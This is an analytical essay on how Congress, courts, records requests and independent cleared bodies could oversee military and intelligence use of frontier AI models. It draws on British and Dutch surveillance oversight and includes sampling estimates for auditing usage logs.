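The proposal would cover only a small part of what governments do with frontier models. It would apply to an AI agent that chooses foreign networks and breaks into them by itself, a use not subject to the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. It would not apply to the 40 vehicles or the million phones. A commander could also avoid it by having an officer click to approve each attack.

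### The new majority and Executive Order 14438

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. Their committee chairs can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has said he will revive its investigations subcommittee and examine contracts with private companies. Democrats and their allies also plan to look into AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and agencies' use of AI surveillance tools.

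Before the handover, Congress questioned executives of Oracle and Nvidia, two companies with classified network agreements. The hearings concerned veterans' health records and chip exports, so they may not have revealed anything about military AI. But they show that committees can call a supplier's leaders when an agency is unhelpful. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* predicts more demands on contractors if agencies withhold their own documents and witnesses.

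President Trump acted against this on 20 November by signing Executive Order 14438. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) quotes its main terms. Contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House and their agency of any "pending or future congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also obey instructions to withhold communications that either the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep certain deliberations confidential. Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from future work.

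Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately but is not self-executing. Agencies must inform their contractors and require them to comply, probably through new contract terms. The White House budget office must issue guidance but has no deadline.

Suppose a House committee asks OpenAI for its classified agreement, its emails with Pentagon officials and the usage records of the office that searched a million phones. OpenAI would have to report the whole request. The instruction to withhold could cover only privileged communications, so it should not by itself prevent OpenAI from handing over the agreement or the usage records, although their classification might.

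It is less clear whether executive privilege covers the emails. In August the Justice Department concluded that the privilege can protect some discussions with private advisers. According to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress*, the department requires that the discussion be confidential, relate to a presidential decision, and involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers. An email about filter settings would seldom qualify. But the executive order allows an agency to decide what is privileged and sets no time limit for the decision, so the committee could wait months for an ordinary document.

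OpenAI might argue that Executive Order 14438 does not apply to its Pentagon agreement. According to Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026), the order covers procurement contracts. The July 2025 awards were "other transaction" agreements, which the law treats as a separate category. The argument would probably fail, because the order does not define a federal contractor and agencies could apply it to any company with at least one procurement contract.

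Under the order, Congress can still enforce a subpoena when the White House tells a company to withhold information, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). Refusing a subpoena can be a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it would have to charge a company for obeying the president. A statute also allows the Senate to ask a court directly to enforce a subpoena against a private company. The House has no equivalent statute, though it has sued on its own authority.

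A similar conflict arose in 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's letters asking for help with wiretaps. President Ford told the company to refuse, and the Justice Department sued to stop it from complying. The federal appeals court in Washington pressed the two sides to negotiate rather than ruling for either, and the dispute lasted until 1978. An AI company could easily wait as long for an answer, and the military might replace the model in question several times before then.

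The White House says Congress has been "harassing private companies", according to AP's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). It has a fair point that a committee should not obtain a president's confidential discussions simply by asking a company for them. But the duty to notify covers every request about federal work, including those that involve nothing confidential.

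Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman called President Trump's order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The order relies on a law about efficient purchasing, and several appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the same law to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated. No court appears to have ruled on Trump's order yet.

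An engineer at an AI developer can still go to Congress on their own. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* explains that the order leaves existing protections for contractors' employees in place, including those who report a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract. These protections do not cover work for the intelligence agencies. They also apply only to individuals, so a company that answers a committee against instructions could still lose its contract.

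### Al Shimari v. CACI

Courts can award damages to victims, which neither Congress nor an inspector general can do in an individual case. The leading example involving a military contractor is *Al Shimari v. CACI*. In 2008, Iraqi men who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, which supplied interrogators to the US Army there. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia held the company liable for its part in the abuse of three of them. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a combined total of $42 million, and CACI appealed.

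An AI supplier could not assume that working for the Pentagon would protect it from such a claim. CACI argued for years that it shared the government's immunity and that judges should not second-guess military decisions. The case still reached a jury, partly because no officer can lawfully order torture.

The differences are larger, though. CACI's interrogators worked inside the prison, while a developer normally supplies a tool and may never learn who used it. The plaintiffs also relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over a few violations nearly all nations condemn, such as torture. A mistaken airstrike does not automatically qualify. Americans whose phones appear in the security office's data could not sue under this law.

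The law may not cover a company that only helped someone else commit an abuse. The Supreme Court took up that question in 2026, in a case about technology that Cisco supplied to the Chinese authorities. If helping is not enough, a plaintiff would probably have to show that a developer's own staff joined a plan to commit the abuse. OpenAI's engineers would come closest to CACI's position if they helped run a targeting system inside a combatant command, which their contract allows.

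Victims could try an ordinary negligence claim instead. But in 2009, in another case about Abu Ghraib, the federal appeals court in Washington blocked such claims against contractors who worked in combat under military command.

Plaintiffs would also have trouble getting evidence. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs had photographs and Army investigations that described what individual interrogators had done. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted strike would need classified logs to prove that the model had picked the target, and the government can ask a judge to exclude the logs as state secrets. The law also gives developers an incentive not to monitor their customers, because a company that learns of an abuse may become liable if it continues to help, and it can more easily plead ignorance if it never looked.

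### Who can challenge secret surveillance

A person who sues in federal court must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Such an injury is very difficult to prove when surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the programme for collecting foreigners' communications. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would.

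The owner of one of the million phones would face the same problem. The broker does not disclose whose records it sold, and the security office does not notify the 400 people on its list. An owner who only suspects a search would probably lose a lawsuit before a judge considered whether the search was legal.

A leak can give plaintiffs the proof they need to establish standing. In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed a secret order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the government had its records. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme. But even plaintiffs with standing can lose because the evidence is secret, as the Wikimedia Foundation did in 2021 in its case against the National Security Agency.

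People facing criminal charges are in a better position, since prosecutors must tell them when evidence comes from certain kinds of intelligence surveillance. In one such case, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that agents had needed a warrant to search for an American's messages in communications already collected under Section 702, but still allowed the evidence. No comparable notice rule clearly covers location data bought from a broker, so prosecutors might build a case from the phone list without the defendant learning of it. Most of the 400 people would never face charges, so they would not get even this chance to find out.

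Developers can sue over how the government treats them. Anthropic's lawsuits were about the company's rights, but its witnesses also had to describe under oath what the company could and could not see of Claude Gov. The public learned more about military monitoring from those statements than from any Pentagon announcement.

### Records lawsuits and reporting

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records without having standing of this kind. The agency should answer within 20 working days, and a requester who gets no proper answer can sue. The agency must then justify to a judge what it withholds, and the judge can order it to release the rest by set dates.

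The Intercept used this procedure to obtain the four developers' Pentagon contracts 14 months after the awards. No inspector general or congressional committee had published them. The release showed that OpenAI's contract has a blacked-out section titled "System Oversight", so a committee now knows to ask for it.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), agencies may withhold classified information, trade secrets and some internal discussions, and judges rarely overrule them on what is classified. A separate law gives five years of protection to proposals and business plans that companies submit for "other transaction" agreements. FOIA covers only records that an agency controls. Usage records on a Pentagon network would normally be covered, even if most were too secret to release, but records that exist only on a developer's computers might not be.

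Reporters often learn how a government is using a company's technology before any official body discloses it. They revealed that the military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid, what Google had agreed to for classified work, and what an Israeli intelligence unit stored in Microsoft's cloud. They depend on sources who may go to prison for disclosing secrets. Reporters' access has also shrunk. CBS News reports that nearly every major news organisation gave up its workspace at the Pentagon in October 2025 after refusing new rules that would have required reporters to get permission to publish even some unclassified information.

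Reporters also can't compel anyone to answer. Axios, for example, could not establish what Claude had done in Venezuela. To find out, someone outside the Pentagon would need the right to read the classified records.

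## Independent review by a cleared outside body

An independent body with cleared staff could read the classified records that reporters can't get. The United States has two partial precedents, the surveillance court and the civil-liberties board. The court would not see a search of bought location data, and at the end of 2025 the board had too few members to open an investigation. Several writers have proposed new reviewers independent of both the developer and the government customer, but only some of these reviewers would examine how the customer uses a model.

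### Panels and registers

In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) asks legislators to create independent technical bodies with security clearances and the authority to verify that contractual limits work in classified deployments. He wrote in March, shortly after OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks, and complained that no outsider could tell whether the agreement's limits worked. He also wants developers to publish which contract provisions they have included and which they have waived.

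Ryan mentions the panels in only one sentence and leaves the details open. To check OpenAI's agreement, a panel would need the full contract, including the blacked-out section on system oversight. It could then load invented location records into the model on the classified network and ask for a list of suspicious phones. If the model complied, the panel would know, without reading any real prompts, that the safeguards had failed this test. Usage logs would show whether anyone had made such a request in actual use.

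A panel that verifies contract limits can only be as strict as the contract. OpenAI's customer has agreed not to track Americans with bought data, which would give a panel a fairly clear rule to apply, but Google's looser terms might leave it with nothing to enforce.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) bases oversight on decisions instead of contracts and proposes that every important decision about a frontier model be recorded before anyone acts on it. The record would name the person who decided and set out the evidence, any objections and whether the decision could still be reversed, with the outcome added later. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary without the evidence or the names of the objectors. The register of these records would cover every military and intelligence programme that uses frontier models. Classification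 could hide an entry's contents but never its existence.

If an office used a frontier model to search a million phones, the public might read that a named official had approved the model's use on bulk personal data, that a colleague had objected, and that the approval expires in six months. A committee would then know enough to ask for the full entry. The information could also help a plaintiff, though it would not prove that the office had searched any particular person's records.

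The register's value depends on what counts as one decision. If the security office files a single entry for "base protection" and runs a hundred searches under it, readers will learn very little from the summary. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this with a separate rule for AI agents, which keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent needs a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose requires, and an expiry date. An agent that searched new phone records every night would need its own entry. But Rosenbacke and colleagues place their supervisor inside each AI laboratory, where it would not normally see a military unit's records, so governments would need a separate cleared reader. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

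### Standards bodies and oversight boards

The proposal with the most support in industry is for an American standards body that would not examine government use. Hassabis called for this body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

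Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once its tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis says the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary. He wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to help test for abilities that bear on national security, but the plan does not cover how agencies use the models.

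Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His version would have more power, but it too would focus on releases.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The government's part then stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to launch their own body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support in the administration. The new authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify auditors, but its enforcement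 powers are unknown. It does not appear to have launched yet.

The FINRA model gets its legal force from government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with no public supervisor could bind its members only by contract. Its position would be similar to that of the voluntary auditors under the White House Accord, which has no penalties and no supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

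An older proposal, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), borrows from nuclear inspection. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres to catch secret training runs. The reports would show whether a chip was busy but not what it was computing, so auditors could not tell a chip ranking targets from one drafting emails.

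Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* recommends Meta's Oversight Board as a blueprint for overseeing AI. The essay's author was a founding member of the board. The board's 21 members review Meta's decisions about what people may post. Their rulings on individual cases bind the company, but their wider recommendations do not. In one case, the board overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities. The author admits that Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board, and argues that an AI version should choose its own members, draw on industry-wide money and look for risks before harm occurs.

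This kind of board is poorly suited to overseeing secret use. A person whose post is removed usually knows it and can appeal, but the owner of a phone on the security office's list doesn't know it is there and so can't appeal. The essay does not mention clearances or classified records. A board like this could still be useful at an earlier stage, for instance by ruling on whether a developer may grant a customer an exception to its usage policy. Its ruling would bind the developer but not the Pentagon.

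| Proposal | What it would examine | Would it see classified use? | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared technical panels | Whether contract limits work in practice | Yes | Not specified |
| Decision register | Decisions to build, release or use a model | Only through a cleared reader | Nothing by itself |
| Industry-funded standards body | Models before release | No | Releases, once its tests become compulsory |
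| Oversight board | A developer's decisions | Not provided for | The developer's decision in a particular case |
| Data centre audits | Use of computing power | No, they would not see content | Unreported training runs |

### Britain's double lock

Other democracies already let independent people read secret records, and their experience is a better guide than any of these proposals. Britain created its Investigatory Powers Commissioner under a 2016 surveillance law. When a minister signs a warrant to intercept someone's messages, a judicial commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge, has to approve it before it takes effect. The judicial commissioner considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court applies when it reviews a government decision. If the judicial commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers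 Commissioner to reconsider the warrant, but has no further appeal.

In an emergency the surveillance can start at once, and the judge must decide within three working days whether to approve it. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the judge can order the service to destroy what it collected.

The Commissioner's office also inspects afterwards. It has roughly 15 judicial commissioners and about 50 other staff, and it covers more than 600 public authorities, from the intelligence services to local councils. Officials must give inspectors the documents and access they need. A panel of scientists advises the judges on new technology. According to the office's annual reports, the judges consider thousands of warrants a year and refuse very few. The low refusal rate could mean that applicants have learned to ask only for what the judges will allow, or that the judges defer to ministers,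 and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

The office's worst known failure concerned MI5, the domestic security service. MI5 had stored intercepted data on systems where it could not properly control who copied the data or when it was deleted. Senior MI5 staff knew of serious problems well before MI5 told the Commissioner in February 2019. Meanwhile, judges had approved warrants based on assurances that were wrong. The Commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, called the handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and required more evidence from MI5 before the judges would approve further warrants. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully for more than four years.

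The judges had seen each application but missed the problem because it was in the storage system. A reviewer of military AI could make the same mistake by approving written plans for a targeting tool without visiting the unit that runs it.

### The two Dutch bodies

The Netherlands splits the work between two bodies. One of them, the TIB, reviews requests to use intrusive powers, such as hacking or interception, after the minister has approved them and before the services act. The TIB has three members. At least two are experienced former judges, and the third seat has gone to technical specialists. If the TIB finds a request unlawful, the minister's permission lapses. In its first year it rejected roughly one request in twenty, a much higher share than in Britain.

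The CTIVD investigates after the services have acted and can search their computer systems. It has at most a few dozen staff. It publishes its reports but puts secret material in an annex for ministers and parliament. In 2022 it reported on software that the services used to search open and commercial sources automatically. It found that the law was written without such powerful tools in mind and gave too little protection. A frontier model that searches bought data would raise much the same question of whether the law protects enough.

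In September 2020 the CTIVD found that the two intelligence services had kept several bulk datasets for too long. The data concerned millions of people, most of whom were of no interest to the services. The CTIVD had no power to enforce this finding, and ministers did not follow its recommendation to destroy the data. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then complained to the CTIVD, whose decisions on complaints are binding. In June 2022 the CTIVD ordered the services to destroy five datasets.

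The main conflict has been over speed. The services complained that advance review was too rigid for cyber operations, in which a target may change servers overnight. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of the checks on such operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can now monitor them as they happen and order them stopped. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 because he thought the bill weakened advance review too much.

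Both Dutch bodies cover the intelligence services, including the military one, but not the army as a whole. In 2020 the newspaper NRC revealed that an army unit had been gathering information about Dutch society during the pandemic. The unit was not part of an intelligence service, so neither body had been supervising it. The British Commissioner doesn't review target selection either. An American law that named only intelligence agencies would leave the same gap and might not cover a Pentagon security office.

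### Designing a reviewer for military AI

The two running examples need review at different times. A search of a million phones is a single decision that can usually wait a day, so a judge could approve or refuse it in advance. Nobody outside the command could approve 40 vehicles every ten minutes, so the reviewers would have to approve the arrangement beforehand, including the time allowed for each vehicle, what the analyst sees and which version of the model is running. They would check the logs afterwards. A new model or a shorter review time would require a new approval.

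The reviewers need complete records for that work: the prompts, the answers, the model's version and standing instructions, and what the analyst did next. Most of these are on the customer's network, while the developer has the details of filters and training, so the right of access has to cover both. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose long agreements that tie evaluators' funding and access together, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Their proposal concerns model testing, but a cleared reviewer would depend on the Pentagon as those evaluators depend on companies, and only a statute would remove that dependence.

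The hardest choice is which standard reviewers should apply. Reviewers who apply only existing law may have to approve the phone search, because no statute clearly forbids it. But if they apply their own ethics, a general can fairly ask who chose them to do so. Britain's "necessary and proportionate" test is a middle option. Parliament enacted it as a legal standard, but it requires a judge to consider whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the likely benefit justifies searching so many people. Congress could write the same words into American law. Under that test, the phone search would probably fail unless the office could point to a specific threat.

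A power to stop use needs rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest escalating steps with time limits, a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and publication of every override. They also want reviewers to record their decisions not to act. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. For a targeting tool, the emergency stop should normally send the work back to human analysts or another approved model, because a complete halt could endanger the unit.

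The US Constitution makes the power to order a unit to stop harder to create than it is in Britain. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive powers to an official whom only Congress can remove. A review body attached to Congress could therefore inspect and report but probably could not give such an order. A body inside the executive branch could, but the president might dismiss its members, as happened at the civil-liberties board. Judges can give binding orders and the president can't dismiss them, so a court is the best place for advance approval of searches like the one of a million phones. A body that reports to Congress is better suited to inspecting targeting tools, though it would have to rely on Congress or the secretary to act on its findings.

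The public needs to know at least how many uses the body reviewed, how many broke the rules, and how often an official overrode the body. Nguyen and colleagues recommend having separate tiers from the first day for public ratings, findings confidential to a company, and classified details, because secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits. A reviewer of government use could publish which rule a unit had broken while keeping the unit's identity and the operation secret.

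An outside body can lose its independence through the way its members are appointed or funded. British commissioners serve fixed three-year terms. The prime minister appoints them on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister, and normally can't remove them without a vote of both houses of parliament. But their office gets its money from the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants they review. Nguyen and colleagues worry about a similar conflict in the FINRA model, and would fund safety specifications entirely with non-industry money. They compare the model with the credit-rating agencies, whose fees before the 2008 crisis came from the companies they rated. A body that reviews the Pentagon should get its money from Congress for several years at a time, outside the defence secretary's budget.

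### How many sessions to check

Even a well-designed body could read only a small part of what soldiers type. In an illustrative audit with invented figures, an auditor draws sessions at random from a military portal and checks each one against the rules. If a share *p* of all sessions breaks the rules, the chance that a sample of *n* sessions contains at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, the auditor needs to sample roughly 3/*p* sessions.

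If 1 session in 1,000 breaks the rules, the auditor needs to read about 3,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, one person could do this in about three months. If the rate is 1 in a million, the auditor needs to read about 3 million sessions, which would keep more than 300 people busy for a year.

A clean result can also leave many breaches undetected. If the auditor reads 3,000 sessions and finds no breaches, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. On a portal with 100 million sessions a year, there could still be nearly 100,000 breaches a year. This assumes the auditor recognises every breach. An auditor who misses half of them needs to read about 6,000 sessions for the same assurance. The body could estimate how many breaches its staff miss by hiding invented ones in the sample and counting how many they find.

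Misuse is rarely spread evenly, so a reviewer who suspects a particular office can check far fewer sessions by sampling there. Suppose a portal handles 2 million sessions in a week, and 20 of them break the rules, all in one security office that ran 2,000 sessions. A random sample of the whole portal would need about 280,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. If the reviewer already suspects the office, a random sample of about 280 of its sessions would give the same chance.

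Random checks are therefore enough to find common faults, such as analysts who paste in data they should not use or filters that often fail. They also give an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is, which targeted checks can't. But they are nearly useless for finding a rare and serious breach, such as the search of a million phones, which might take place in a single session. To find it, a reviewer should look first at sessions with large files of personal data, at newly approved users and at offices with power over people in the United States. Some checks need no sampling. For example, a simple program could list every target approval that took less than 20 seconds.

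Neither method works if the evidence is missing from the logs or looks innocent. The phone search could still look like an ordinary coding request, and a unit could run a copy of an open-source model without the auditor's knowledge. Someone inside would have to report such cases. British law lets people take information about surveillance to the Commissioner without breaching a duty of confidence. An American reviewer would need a similar channel, open to soldiers and contractors as well as developers' staff, with protection against dismissal and prosecution.

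### Secrecy, delay and legitimacy

An intelligence service will object first to giving more people access to its secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, so the warning deserves weight, but it applies most strongly to a central archive. Reviewers of government use could read the records on the customer's network and take away only their findings, as inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands largely do. A sudden rise in entries on a public register could reveal an operation, as usage records can, but publishing the entries in batches some months late would remove most of that risk.

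Delay is a serious objection to requiring advance approval during a battle, but few uses of a frontier model happen in battle. The security office can wait for a judge. For other uses, approving the arrangement and having an emergency procedure like Britain's would let the work start immediately. Any delay would mostly affect the introduction of new tools. A government in a hurry, such as one that has ordered a "wartime" approach to testing, will resent even that delay.

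The administration would probably argue, as it did against Anthropic, that unelected people should not control military decisions. That argument is weaker against a review body, because a company answers to its owners, while the body would apply a law that elected legislators had passed and could change. The body also would not choose targets or strategy, and a commander who lost a ruling could appeal. The argument does count against the two proposals that rely on private bodies, since neither an industry-funded organisation nor a board that elects its own members has a public mandate. Nguyen and colleagues add that allies would hesitate to accept an American industry body as a judge of international standards, and propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

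Creating a cleared American body with real powers requires an act of Congress, and the new Democratic majorities are well short of the votes to override a veto. Until that changes, Congress could attach a smaller version to money the Pentagon needs, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their register. Committees would know which records to demand even if this version only required a list of the programmes that use a frontier model, with a responsible official and an expiry date for each.
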